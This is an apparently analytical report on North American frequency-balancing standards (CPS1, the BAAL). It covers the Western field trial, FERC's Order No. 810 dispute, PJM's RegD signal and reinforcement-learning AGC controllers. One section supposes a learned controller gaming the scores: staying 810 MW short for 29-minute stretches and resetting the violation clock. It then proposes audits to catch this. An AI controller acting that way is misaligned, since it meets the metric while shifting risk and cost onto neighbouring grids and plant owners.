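When unsteady frequency makes grid-driven clocks drift too far, operators shift the scheduled frequency for a few hours to bring them back. The West averaged 100 of these manual time corrections a year from 2006 to 2010 and 170 from 2011 to 2013. The hours spent on them rose from 579 to 1,066 a year, or about 12 percent of the year. WECC reports that the average drift corrected each year nearly doubled, from 441 to 850 seconds, but its yearly figures give 565 seconds for the earlier period, so the increase was about 50 percent.

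BAAL violations fell from 23 in 2011 to 7 in 2013, apparently because areas were learning to work with the new limit. The entire drop was in violations of the high limit, where an area generates too much. These fell from 17 to 1, while violations of the low limit, where an area is short of power, went from 6 to 3 and back to 6.

### Less steady, but still within the target

The Western target for one-minute frequency error, epsilon 1, is 22.8 mHz, so 18 mHz is a pass. Using the formula for an interconnection's CPS1 score, and treating WECC's figures as RMS values like the targets it plots them against:

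score in 2009 = [2 − (10 / 22.8)²] × 100 = 181 percent

score in 2013 = [2 − (18 / 22.8)²] × 100 = 138 percent

The average Western area could therefore lose more than 40 points and still pass easily. The mean squared error, which CPS1 limits, more than tripled, from 19 percent of the allowance to 62 percent.

The results are worse over longer periods. The ten-minute error rose from 8 mHz to 15 mHz by 2013. The Western target implies a historic ten-minute error of about 7.2 mHz (22.8 mHz divided by the square root of ten), about half the 2013 level. NERC had warned that CPS1 could miss such a change. CPS2 limited ten-minute averages of ACE, but the BAAL has no equivalent limit.

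The mean squared one-minute frequency error is the sum of the mean squared ten-minute error and the variation within each ten-minute period. Between 2009 and 2013 it rose by 224 mHz², from 100 to 324, while the ten-minute part rose by 161 mHz², from 64 to 225. About 70 percent of the increase therefore came from deviations that persisted from one minute to the next rather than from faster jitter. Areas that let a moderate ACE stand, instead of bringing it back within L10 every ten minutes, would produce this pattern.

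### Did the new limit cause it?

The timing suggests that the trial at least partly caused the increase. The largest rise came between 2009 and 2010, and WECC notes one immediately after the trial started on 1 March.

But the comparison uses only one year before the trial, 2009, which may have been unusually calm. It had the fewest manual time corrections of any year from 2006 to 2013, and WECC calls it somewhat anomalous. A regional standard for automatic time-error correction also took effect that July, and the mix of power plants was changing. Areas outside the trial shared the same frequency, so there was no control group.

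Changes to the cap on ACE do little to separate these causes. Time corrections jumped in 2011, the year the participants effectively removed the cap, but neither they nor frequency error fell when the cap returned in 2013. WECC could not link the trial to inadvertent interchange because errors in some areas' energy management systems had distorted the totals. The BAAL probably accounts for a good part of the rise in frequency error, but these data do not show how much.

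### Lost reliability or needless control?

If the BAAL did cause most of the increase, it may have reduced reliability. WECC's report states a general consensus that reliability decreases as frequency error increases. When frequency is already low, the grid has less room to absorb the loss of a large plant. A small increase in the typical error can also make large deviations much more common. If one-minute errors followed a normal distribution, an RMS error of 10 mHz would practically never take Western frequency past the trigger limits, which are 68 mHz from schedule. An RMS error of 18 mHz would do so for about 75 minutes a year. Actual errors don't follow a normal distribution that far out, so these figures are only a rough guide.

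The other reading is that CPS2 had made areas hold frequency more tightly than the grid needed. The stated purpose of NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-001-2* is "To control Interconnection frequency within defined limits", and frequency was still within them. Dropping CPS2 also ended the corrections that had made the frequency error worse. The lost margin was small too. BAL-003-2 allows for a frequency drop of up to 280 mHz in the West after a very large loss of generation, and starting 18 mHz low instead of 10 uses up another 8 mHz, about 3 percent of that.

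Time corrections are weak evidence of harm too, because their number depends on how much clock drift operators tolerate. WECC expected far fewer corrections once the West raised its threshold to 30 seconds. In October 2018, NERC supported a FERC proposal to remove the industry's business practice standards for time correction from federal regulations.

On frequency alone, the second reading seems closer to the truth, but the trial did not test it fully. If the gain was less needless control, the evidence would be less movement and wear at power plants. WECC's six evaluation criteria measured neither. They covered frequency error, time corrections, inadvertent interchange, transmission problems, unscheduled flows and CPS scores, so the report documents the drawbacks of looser control in some detail but does not measure its main benefit.

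### What happened on the transmission lines

A stronger reason for concern about ACE is that the imbalance sends power over lines that may already be full. An area that is 200 MW short draws 200 MW from its neighbours, whatever the frequency. If the path between them is near its system operating limit (the most power it may carry), the extra flow can exceed that limit.

WECC's working group studied 19 cases from March 2013 to April 2014 in which flow exceeded a system operating limit. For each case, it estimated how much each area's ACE had added to the flow on the path. A separate task force used the same method on events in which unscheduled flow, the difference between a path's actual and scheduled flow, had taken the path close to or beyond its limit.

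| Events | Number | ACE enough to exceed the limit on top of scheduled flow | ACE combined with other unscheduled flow | Reducing ACE helped end the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limit exceedances, 2013–14 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| California–Oregon Intertie, 2012–13 | 28 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| TOT 3 (Wyoming and Colorado), 2013 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TOT 1A, 2013 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

WECC concluded that the larger ACE values permitted by the BAAL contributed to about 33 percent of operating limit exceedances and were a major cause of about 17 percent. Those figures do not match its table of the 19 events, which lists ACE as a cause of at most five, or 26 percent. The table lists other unscheduled flow as a cause of eight events and a sudden reduction of the path's limit as a cause of five, for example after the loss of a line.

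Both sets of percentages may overstate the effect of the new rule because the method measured the contribution of all ACE, including the part CPS2 would have allowed. WECC acknowledges that ACE could also add significantly to unscheduled flow under CPS2. In five of the 19 events, the reliability coordinator asked an area to bring its ACE back within L10, which is better evidence of extra ACE. Such requests also gave coordinators a remedy, since reducing ACE helped to end more than half of the exceedances, including some that ACE had not caused.

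The California–Oregon Intertie is the worst case for the BAAL. ACE was part of the cause in as many as 22 of its 28 events, and most of the study period fell in the two years without an effective cap. WECC staff chose the 2012 events to cover a wide variety of conditions, so this share is not an estimate for all events on the path. The share is still far higher than the 33 percent in the report's conclusions, which omit the intertie figure.

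Operators can also relieve a crowded path with phase shifters, transformers that steer power onto other lines. The hours they had to coordinate these devices rose sharply on TOT 3 in 2011 and on the intertie in 2012, again while there was no effective cap. Because each path had only one such year, WECC thought weather, changes in the mix of plants or unusual operating conditions were more likely causes.

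### The dispute before FERC

When FERC considered the BAAL for approval, the sharpest objection came from Powerex, BC Hydro's electricity trading subsidiary. It argued that areas with commercial interests could "deliberately reduce their control of imbalances" and rely on the grid instead of paying to balance themselves. The resulting flows would use transmission capacity on neighbouring systems, and customers who had paid for that capacity could lose it.

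Powerex wanted areas to disclose their ACE and BAAL values and to reduce their ACE before anyone curtailed transmission customers. It also asked for guidance on deliberate imbalances and for reports every six months. Tri-State, a power cooperative, agreed with Powerex's comments.

NERC replied that the trial had produced no "positive evidence" that the BAAL caused harmful swings in ACE or overloaded lines. It said that a line can exceed its limit even when every ACE is zero. NERC also opposed FERC's plan to require a follow-up study, because the data would not prove that ACE was the cause. As a first step, it offered to count the exceedances that happened while an area's ACE was within its BAAL.

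In Order No. 810, FERC did not fully side with either party. It found no support in the record for the claim that areas had relied on the rest of the grid to cover their imbalances during the trial, and called Powerex's assertions "largely speculative". Powerex had cited a rise in curtailed transactions on TOT 3, but FERC listed other possible causes, including outages at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California and poor hydroelectric conditions. WECC's staff had also reviewed Powerex's estimate of the BAAL's effect on the California–Oregon Intertie and concluded that incorrect assumptions made it far too high.

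FERC also rejected NERC's position. It reasoned that the trial may not have been conclusive, but NERC's report had not ruled out large ACE swings as a cause of the unscheduled flows. FERC therefore approved the standard and ordered NERC to analyse the first two years of experience, using all relevant events or a representative sample. If it became clear during that time that the BAAL was causing lines to exceed their limits, NERC had to report it at once and recommend remedies.

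Powerex's claim about the flows was better supported than its claim about motive. The staff review that FERC relied on dates from a WECC board meeting in January 2013, and the task force that found that ACE contributed to most of the intertie events was formed around that time. The task force's findings are compatible with the staff's criticism, since ACE can contribute to most events by less than Powerex had estimated. But they make it hard to dismiss the claim about the flows as speculation.

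The balancing standards do not distinguish deliberate shortfalls from accidental ones. An area may be short because its wind forecast was wrong or because it chose not to buy power, and the effect on the line is the same. FERC told Powerex to report specific cases of deliberate misconduct but did not order the disclosure of ACE values that would have helped an outsider find such cases.

FERC later raised a similar concern in Order No. 835, which dealt with recovery from sudden losses. NERC's *2017-06 Modifications to BAL-002-2* (2018) recounts FERC's concern that an area out of balance for a long time was "leaning on the system".

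### A calmer trial in the East

Eastern areas had much less trouble. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told FERC that the Eastern trial had run for nearly ten years and that about two thirds of the interconnection had operated under the BAAL without problems. Three large grid operators, MISO, ISO New England and PJM, reported that manual time corrections in the East had declined during the trial. They and others wanted NERC to study only the West.

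FERC included the East anyway because fewer than 20 percent of its balancing authorities had taken part, by FERC's count 11 of the 71 in the interconnection. Both descriptions can be right if the participants were mostly large, but then the trial would be weaker evidence about small areas, for which the BAAL is relatively strict.

The East's experience is evidence against the idea that the BAAL necessarily makes frequency less steady. But it does not show that the rule is harmless in the West, where the same ACE can have a larger effect because a few long paths carry much of the power between regions.

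### The 2018 filing

On 1 October 2018, a little over two years after BAL-001-2 took effect, NERC submitted the study FERC had ordered. According to a notice from the law firm Balch & Bingham, *NERC Submits Informational Filing Regarding Reliability Standard BAL-001-2* (2018), the study covers the standard's potential effect on operating limit exceedances in the West and East. The notice does not report the study's conclusion, and NERC's index of filings lists the study without a summary.

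FERC left it to NERC to propose a cap on ACE in the Western Interconnection if the data showed a need, and BAL-001-2 remains in force without one. This suggests that NERC was not convinced a cap was needed, but it does not show how often ACE within the BAAL had helped to overload a line.

### Frequency performance now

In the fourth quarter of 2025, Western areas averaged the fewest minutes beyond the BAAL and the fewest excursions longer than 20 minutes of any quarter on record, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). An earlier edition of the indicator, WECC's *System Operation Outside Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL)*, shows that both measures were also better than their rolling averages in the third quarter of 2021.

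The same dashboard rates Western frequency red for that quarter. After a major loss of generation and load in Wyoming and South Dakota, frequency was unstable for 12 minutes and ranged from 59.83 to 60.08 Hz, beyond both trigger limits. The two ratings are consistent because 12 minutes is too short to count as a long excursion or to violate the BAAL. An area can therefore have an excellent record under the standard in a quarter with a severe disturbance. Low BAAL counts also do not show whether one-minute frequency error has fallen since 2013, when areas rarely violated the limit even though the error was 18 mHz.

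For North America as a whole, NERC publishes more about the response to sudden losses than about everyday balancing. The table of reliability indicators in NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) has no entry for CPS1 or the BAAL. It does cover frequency response, and the report gives these results for the 2024 operating year:

| Interconnection | Events measured | Median response (MW per 0.1 Hz) | Lowest response (MW per 0.1 Hz) | Smallest margin above automatic load shedding (Hz) |
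|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 44 | 2,321 | 1,227 | 0.439 |
| Western | 15 | 2,220 | 1,279 | 0.334 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 23 | 1,440 | 869 | 0.544 |
| Quebec | 63 | 713 | 283 | 0.649 |

None of these events came close to triggering automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls too far. No interconnection's response fell below its obligation in 2024. Over the five years from 2020, the response improved in Texas and the West and held steady in the East and Quebec. But Quebec's response in the first seconds, while frequency is still falling, declined over that period. NERC attributes this to an unusually large number of events in the summer of 2023, some connected with wildfires.

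Texas also recovers quickly after losing generation. In 2025 it restored ACE in 5.0 minutes on average, a third of the time allowed, according to Texas RE's *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis*.

The balancing standards are only part of the reason frequency has stayed steady. NERC says batteries in Texas and the West are improving frequency control, but their owners mostly built them for other reasons. Batteries also reduce the number of measurable events. Texas RE counted 30 in 2016 and 6 in 2025, and WECC has suspended its frequency response indicator because there were too few events.

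Exceedances of the operating limits that guard against cascading outages have similarly declined, but the cause is doubtful. In 2024 the East and Quebec together had one exceedance longer than ten minutes, against a five-year average of 12, and the West and Texas had none. The earlier Eastern counts were high largely because one company, after upgrading its tracking, began reporting many more exceedances in 2019 and then worked to reduce them. The figures also exclude ordinary system operating limits, the kind at issue in the Western trial.

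NERC's newest State of Reliability report, released on 24 June 2026, found that the grid remained reliable in 2025 but with a shrinking margin for error (as summarised by the American Public Power Association, 2026). The forced outage rate of conventional plants rose to 9.2 percent, above the usual 7 to 8 percent, which leaves operators with fewer reserves when an area runs short of generation.

Demand has become less predictable as well. Twice in 2025, data centres cut their consumption by more than 1,000 MW in a single event. At the median frequency response for 2024, a sudden drop of 1,000 MW would raise Eastern frequency by about 0.043 Hz, four fifths of the way to the high trigger limit. The 15-minute recovery rule applies only to lost supply. In 2007 FERC asked NERC to address sudden losses of demand too, and in Order No. 810 it accepted BAL-001-2 as meeting that request. An area that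 loses a data centre's load therefore has to get back in balance under CPS1 and the BAAL.

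## Can a controller score well and still leave the grid worse off?

A controller can pass both CPS1 and the BAAL and still harm the grid. Both depend only on one-minute averages of ACE and frequency, so they don't detect some kinds of harm. A severe shortage that ends within 30 minutes also has very little effect on an area's measured performance.

### Half an hour at 810 MW short

Take the Eastern area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz and a peak load of about 11,000 MW. Suppose it is 810 MW short for exactly 30 minutes while frequency is 0.04 Hz low. For each of those minutes:

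minute factor = (−810 / 1,000) × (−0.04) = 0.0324 Hz²

CF for the minute = 0.0324 / 0.018² = 100

CPS1 for the minute = (2 − 100) × 100 = −9,800 percent

The area is adding to the frequency error at 100 times the allowed rate. At the East's 2025 bias settings, the ACEs of all the areas add up to −1,886 MW at this frequency. An area with 2 percent of the total bias is causing 43 percent of the shortage. But a year has 525,600 minutes:

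fall in annual CPS1 = (30 × 100 / 525,600) × 100 = 0.57 percentage points

If the area would otherwise have scored 160 percent, it scores 159.4 percent. It could repeat the episode about 105 times in a year, or twice a week, before failing.

The BAAL at this frequency is 73 MW, so the area is 737 MW beyond it. This is not a violation, because a violation begins with the thirty-first minute. An identical area that was 1 MW beyond its limit for 31 minutes would be in violation. The 30-minute rule does not take into account the size of an excess, and neither did CPS2.

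Under NERC's standard, the count restarts after one minute inside the limit, or one with too few valid frequency readings. The area could get back inside by adding 737 MW, which would take a very large fleet of batteries or fast hydroelectric plants, or it could wait for frequency to change. The limit loosens to 810 MW at 59.9964 Hz, so if frequency averages slightly more than that for one minute, the count restarts even though the area has corrected nothing. The area can then spend another 30 minutes outside the limit, and only CPS1 limits how often this happens. A smaller excess can last much longer in total. If the area is 81 MW short at the original frequency, its CF is 10, and it could spend about 550 hours a year in that state, in half-hour stretches, and still pass CPS1.

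In the 810 MW case, other rules would probably apply and people would probably step in. If a plant trip large enough to count under BAL-002-3 caused the shortage, the area would have 15 minutes to recover. If the shortage built up gradually, the main safeguard would be the reliability coordinator, and NERC's nonbinding guidance is to call the coordinator after 15 minutes. The area would also owe its neighbours about 385 MWh, because 770 of the 810 MW is interchange error.

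### Harms that neither score measures

The same area can do other kinds of harm without any loss of score.

| Harm | Example | Effect on the scores | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings within a minute | ACE is +400 MW for 30 seconds, then −400 MW for 30 seconds | Average ACE is zero, so CPS1 for the minute is 200 percent | Plant owners, or an auditor who reads the stored samples |
| Overload of a particular line | AGC moves 200 MW of output from one end of the area to the other | None, because ACE does not change | Transmission operators and the reliability coordinator, using system operating limits |
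| Wear on plants | AGC reverses its commands every few seconds | None if ACE stays the same | Plant owners, through ramp limits and contracts |
| Cost | AGC uses expensive plants when cheap ones have room to move | None | Market monitors and utility regulators |
| Imbalance while frequency is on schedule | The area is 810 MW short at exactly 60 Hz | CPS1 for the minute is 200 percent, and no BAAL applies | Neighbours, from records of inadvertent interchange, or the reliability coordinator if a line is full |

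In the last case, a large shortage scores better than the area's usual 160 percent. The same shortage would score even better if frequency were slightly high. Powerex's objection before FERC was about shortages of this kind, which neighbours have to cover whether or not they disturb frequency.

These safeguards work at different speeds. A coordinator can order an area to correct its ACE within minutes if a line is near its limit. Areas account for inadvertent interchange later, and repaying the energy does not restore the transmission capacity it used. Wear on generating plants may take years to show. A utility that owns its plants has good reason to limit that wear, but a market operator such as PJM sends AGC signals to plants that belong to other companies.

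### What people would not do and an optimiser might

Human operators would be unlikely to hold an area 810 MW short until the thirtieth minute, let it recover for one minute and start again. They know what the limit is for, and the reliability coordinator would call them about the shortfall. The scheme would also take constant attention, and its benefit would be hard to defend in an investigation.

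People do use the leeway in the rules, though. Frequency in the West became less steady after areas no longer had to meet CPS2, and NERC has long let balancing authorities program AGC to optimise their own compliance scores. An optimiser could take this much further because it learns to maximise a reward, a number that reflects the standard's purpose only as far as its designers built that purpose in.

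Suppose designers train a controller in a simulator, rewarding low cost and subtracting a large penalty for each BAAL violation and each failing CPS1 score. If power costs $1,000 per MWh during a shortage, running 810 MW short for half an hour avoids about $405,000 of generation or purchases and brings no penalty. If the area can later return the 385 MWh it owes at $30 per MWh, it spends less than $12,000. A learning method that explored output patterns for long enough, and could track how many minutes the area had been outside its limit, would likely settle on this one.

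A reward based on CPS1 alone would produce a different fault. For a given frequency error, the score rises linearly and without limit as ACE grows in the helpful direction. If the area is too small to change frequency much, the controller therefore scores best by generating as much as possible when frequency is low and as little as possible when it is high, even if the error is only 0.001 Hz. Plants would swing back and forth with every small change in frequency. Texas and Quebec do not have this problem because each has a single area.

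Credits also let a controller offset harm in its score. If the area is 810 MW over for half an hour while frequency is 0.04 Hz low, its annual score rises by 0.57 points, exactly cancelling the earlier loss. But the second half hour may not make up for the risk to the grid during the first. If a large plant had tripped during that first half hour, frequency would have started falling from a lower point.

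All of this is inferred from the formulas, not observed in an experiment where a controller learned such behaviour. A controller might never learn these patterns in training, particularly if the simulator covers only a few minutes at a time or the reward also penalises large ACE. The reward functions of published controllers, which the next section covers, therefore matter a good deal.

### How outcome standards have failed elsewhere

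In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese argues that the case for outcome standards is still largely theoretical and that they work badly when a regulator cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. His essay in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), lists four problems: conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision.

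Tunnel vision occurs when a standard covers one goal and firms meet it at the expense of others. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them, and some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually wrote a standard that covered both child resistance and adult access. In balancing, CPS1 and the BAAL similarly give a controller no incentive to account for wear, cost or line flows.

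Volkswagen is the best-known case of gaming. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The deception lasted nearly seven years. It was discovered because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015).

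CPS1 is harder to cheat in this way because it counts every valid minute of real operation, leaving no separate test for software to recognise. An older diesel case is a closer comparison. In the 1990s, truck engine makers had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* how manufacturers programmed engines to pass at those points and to pollute more during long drives on the open road. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million. An AGC controller would not need to detect a test, because it reads frequency every few seconds and can use it to work out how much an error at that moment will hurt its score.

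New Zealand's leaky buildings show what happens when nobody can judge the outcome in time. In 1993 the country replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. Builders then put up many Mediterranean-style houses without eaves, often with untreated timber behind plaster-like cladding and no drainage gap. Rain got in and rotted the frames. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that 22,000 to 89,000 homes had such problems. The estimated cost was NZ$11.3 billion for the middle forecast of 42,000 homes.

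Layton warns that this figure is not the net cost of the reform. It leaves out the benefits of cheaper and more varied building, and some houses would have leaked under the old rules. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) also puts most of the blame on oversight. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules, but regulators there reacted sooner. In New Zealand, local authorities and private certifiers could not tell whether unfamiliar designs would perform, and developers could choose whom to ask for approval. When the government replaced the system in 2004, it kept the performance-based approach in a form that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* calls more conservative.

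Poor balancing is much easier to detect than a leaky house, because an area's ACE is visible within seconds, while a rotten frame may stay hidden for years. But a controller can also wear out a turbine or battery early, and that damage may stay hidden much as the rot does.

### PJM's fast regulation signal

In PJM, plants could follow the AGC signal perfectly and still make ACE worse. PJM buys "regulation" from plants and batteries that agree to follow this signal. FERC's *Frequency Regulation Compensation in the Organized Wholesale Power Markets* (2011) required market operators to base part of the payment on how much regulation a resource provides while accurately following the signal.

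PJM's controller calculated one correction and filtered it into two signals (Bhattacharjee, Benner and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability Assessment of Regulating Reserve Product Bifurcation in PJM*). RegA carried the slow part, for conventional plants, and RegD carried the fast part, for batteries and other quick resources. Because a battery runs empty if it discharges for too long, PJM designed RegD to add up to about zero over 15 minutes.

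Suppose PJM is short of power for 15 minutes while a 100 MW battery follows the RegD signal. The battery helps by discharging 100 MW for the first half of that time, but then follows the signal to recharge at 100 MW, which adds to the shortage. *Regulation Market Issues Senior Task Force* (Croop, 2016), a presentation by a PJM engineer, describes the signal as going against ACE control to stay neutral. The battery's performance score gave equal weight to accuracy, delay and precision, all measured by comparing its output with the signal, so the battery could earn full marks throughout.

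In 2013 PJM reported that control was the same or better by CPS1 and the BAAL as fast resources joined the market. But PJM's *Fast Response Regulation (RegD) Resources Operational Impact* (2015) described declining benefits. The design had worked acceptably with fewer batteries, but RegD resources were now providing more than 42 percent of the required regulation on average, and at times as much as 70 percent. When their signal reversed during the steep changes in demand in the morning and evening, dispatchers had few other resources left to control ACE. PJM warned that this could lead to more excursions beyond the BAAL, though it gave no count of them.

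The battery owners were doing what PJM had asked and paid them to do, so PJM had to change the signal. Stricter scoring would not have helped much. Croop proposed to withhold credit for accuracy and delay whenever precision fell below 75 percent, but a battery that followed a harmful signal exactly would still have scored 100.

PJM changed its RegD signal in January 2017. The new signal returned to neutral over 30 minutes when conditions allowed, and otherwise kept the batteries helping. PJM's *Regulation Market Issues Senior Task Force Final Report* (2018) includes an objection from Beacon Power, which ran a 20 MW flywheel plant. Beacon wanted PJM to keep the signal neutral and buy a better mix of fast and slow resources. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the Energy Storage Association complained to FERC that PJM's changes could cut the useful life of storage equipment by up to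 half. If that was right, PJM improved its ACE partly by wearing out other companies' equipment, and no balancing score counts that wear.

PJM also tried to change how it paid for regulation, but FERC rejected the filing, according to PJM's history of the reforms (2022). PJM merged the two signals in October 2025. On 1 December 2026 it split regulation again, this time into one product that raises output and another that lowers it, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Regulation Redesign Enters Final Phase* (2026).

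Before the merger, *Single Regulation Signal Modeling and Analysis* (Moscovitz and Sweet, 2023) compared the two signals with a modeled single signal, using data from one day in December 2022. In the table, movement is the total distance the signal travels in an hour, divided by the capacity assigned to follow it.

| Case | Movement per hour | Average distance of ACE from zero (MW) | Time with ACE more than 493 MW from zero |
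|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals, about 470 MW (actual) | 6.3 for RegA, 29.7 for RegD | 190 | 6.5% |
| One signal, 500 MW (model) | 9.0 | 177 | 2.6% |
| One signal, 400 MW (model) | 11.4 | 213 | 7.9% |
| One signal, 300 MW (model) | 11.3 | 290 | 17.7% |

The single signal controlled ACE better than the old pair with 500 MW, but worse with 400 MW. In the 500 MW case, it also moved less than a third as much as RegD. One modelled day is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but the comparison suggests that much of RegD's movement did little to control ACE.

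Bhattacharjee and colleagues then simulated the split by direction for one week in each season. The average size of ACE fell in all four weeks, including a drop from 175 to 140 MW in spring. In the summer week, however, the number of ten-minute periods beyond the old CPS2 limit fell only from 203 to 202. The simulation assumed perfect forecasts, so real results may differ.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix for the BAAL would be to count all the minutes an area spends beyond it, as PJM already does for its own purposes, so that an area would gain nothing by restarting the clock. NERC could also weight each minute by the size of the excess. The area that was 737 MW beyond its limit for 30 minutes would then accumulate 22,110 megawatt-minutes, compared with 31 for the area that was 1 MW over for 31 minutes.

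Neither change would affect an area that is 810 MW short at 60 Hz. Limiting that shortfall would require a cap on ACE that applies at any frequency, like the one Western areas used for most of their field trial. A tight cap would bring back some of the needless corrections that led NERC to abandon CPS2, so the cap would have to be loose or apply only when a transmission path is nearly full. PJM's analysts still use the old CPS2 limit as one of several measures of a signal. A measure that is sometimes wrong does less damage when it is internal than when it is binding, because operators can ignore it when it makes no sense.

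To reduce wear, an authority can measure movement as Moscovitz and Sweet did and set a limit or a price on it. Limits on ramping would also make the 30-minute trick harder. If an area's plants could move by only 15 MW per minute, they would need 49 minutes to make up 737 MW. But the same limit would slow the area's recovery from a real emergency, and changes in frequency could still restart the count. A price seems better suited. PJM's payment formula paid fast resources more for more movement, which Beacon defended as payment for work done. If the operator bears that cost and its controller accounts for it, the controller will tend to limit movement. If the controller's owner receives the payment, the owner has an incentive to increase movement.

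The direction of a signal matters as much as how far it moves. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recommended a single signal equal to the filtered inverse of ACE in its *Regulation Market Proposal* (2023). Apart from the delay that filtering adds, a plant that follows this signal always works to reduce ACE.

Audits of raw data could reveal much of what the scores miss. An auditor can look for swings within each minute in the stored readings and check how long BAAL excursions last. Ordinary excursions should become steadily rarer as they get longer, but a controller that timed its returns to the 30-minute limit would produce a cluster at 29 and 30 minutes. An unusual number of invalid frequency readings near the end of long excursions would also need an explanation. These checks are easy enough to run every month, and if they were left to an audit every three years, a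 bad pattern could do harm for a long time before it was found.

NERC could also require authorities to keep AGC's commands to the plants, so that auditors could find out how the controller produced a pattern. But the pattern alone would not be a violation, because an area that returns within its limit every thirtieth minute and passes CPS1 complies with BAL-001-2, even if its controller times those returns to avoid a violation.

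## Which learned controllers have been built for this task, and how were they tested?

Most learned controllers for AGC use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns to favour the actions that earn more. Researchers have tested these controllers in simulators, and there is no public record of a balancing authority running one on a live grid. The most complete CPS1 results come from Chinese studies that are more than ten years old.

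### How a controller learns to balance

The designer of a learned controller chooses what it observes, what it can change, what it is rewarded for and where it is trained. Zhou's (2013) doctoral thesis from Hong Kong, *Multi-objective Generation Control and Optimization for Large-scale Power System Dispatch*, describes a controller that uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and is simple enough to follow by hand.

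The controller observes the current value of CPS1, sorted into 23 bands, and whether ACE is positive or negative, which makes 46 possible states. Every three seconds it picks one of 15 changes to the total AGC command, ranging from −500 to +500 MW and including no change. It keeps a table of 690 values, one for each pairing of a state with an action. Each value estimates the rewards that will follow from taking that action in that state. After every step the program corrects one entry:

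new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the old value is −40, the reward is −10 and the best value in the next state is −20, then the target is −10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −28, and the entry moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −38.8. The controller chooses actions at random at first, then chooses the best-rated action more and more often as the values settle.

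Zhou trains the controller on a model of two connected areas because random commands could endanger a real grid. At first, a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller works alongside it. Zhou then lowers the PI controller's gains step by step to zero, so that the learned controller operates alone.

The table is small because it omits a lot of information. In the Eastern area, where B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, an ACE of −5 MW with frequency 0.04 Hz low gives a CPS1 of 138 percent, and so does an ACE of −200 MW with frequency 0.001 Hz low. These are the same state in the table, so the controller has the same preferred command for both, although the second shortage is 40 times as large as the first.

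The discount factor also limits how far ahead the controller plans. A reward ten steps (30 seconds) away counts for 35 percent of an immediate one, and a reward half an hour away counts for practically nothing. For that reason, and because it has no count of the minutes, this controller could not learn the trick described in the previous section of returning inside the BAAL every thirtieth minute.

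### Tuning, dividing or replacing

Zhou's controller replaces the conventional control rule, while other designs keep more of it. In *Enhancing PI control in microgrids using machine-learning techniques*, a learning program adjusts the two gains of a PI controller as conditions change, and the PI rule still calculates the correction. The controllers in *Online event-triggered switching load frequency control of islanded microgrids through machine learning* keep the PI form but use a neural network for the proportional part, leaving the integral part linear so that frequency returns to schedule.

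A learning program can also be used only to divide the AGC signal among plants. *Stochastic optimal generation command dispatch based on improved hierarchical reinforcement learning approach* describes a program that groups plants by how slowly they respond, then learns their participation factors, accounting for generating error, spare hydroelectric capacity and cost. *Q-learning approach for hierarchical AGC scheme of interconnected power grids* combines two learners, one that sets the total command and one that divides it. How the signal is divided can affect ACE, because slow plants take longer to respond to a command.

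### CPS1 as a reward

Yu Tao, who co-supervised Zhou's thesis, developed this approach with colleagues in a series of papers. Chinese grid operators had adopted NERC's control performance standards (CPS), East China in 2001 and China Southern Power Grid in 2005. A score averaged over a long period resembles the accumulated reward that a learning program maximises, and *Q-learning based dynamic optimal CPS control methodology for interconnected power systems* uses the CPS values as the reward.

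Zhou's reward for the Q-learning controller is zero at best and otherwise negative. It depends on the value of CPS1 at that moment:

| CPS1 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 200 percent or more | None |
| 100 to just under 200 percent | Grows with the square of ACE, plus a penalty for large commands |
| Under 100 percent | Grows with the square of the gap between CPS1 and a target, plus a penalty for large commands |

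The reward stops rising at 200 percent, so the controller gains nothing by swinging its plants to exploit every small frequency error, as it might if the reward were CPS1 alone. But the reward also does not penalize an ACE in the helpful direction, however large.

Thermal plants in China typically take between half a minute and two minutes to respond to AGC, so the latest command may have contributed little to an improvement in ACE. The Q(λ) method in *Stochastic optimal relaxed automatic generation control in non-Markov environment* (2011) therefore spreads each correction over earlier commands too. With Zhou's settings and a command every four seconds, a command sent 20 seconds ago gets about 35 percent of the weight of the latest one, and one sent a minute ago gets about 4 percent.

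Slower plants still lowered the score. In one-day tests on the two-area model, CPS1 averaged 197.7 percent when plants had an 8-second delay and could change output by 10 percent of capacity per minute. It averaged 183.4 percent when the delay was 60 seconds and the limit was 3 percent per minute, and training took almost four times as long.

### Thirty days on a model of China's southern grid

Zhou then used an existing model of China Southern Power Grid from the dispatch centre's projects. The model has four provincial areas, and Guangdong accounts for two thirds of the total frequency bias. The load in each province changed at random every ten minutes, by less than 1,500 MW, for 30 simulated days. In a second set of runs, each province's natural frequency response also varied at random by up to 10 percent.

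The baseline was an improved PI controller from NARI, whose AGC systems several large Chinese grids already used. The table gives the scores for Guangdong. "Varied" refers to the second set of runs. R(λ) is a later learning method that maximises average reward without discounting.

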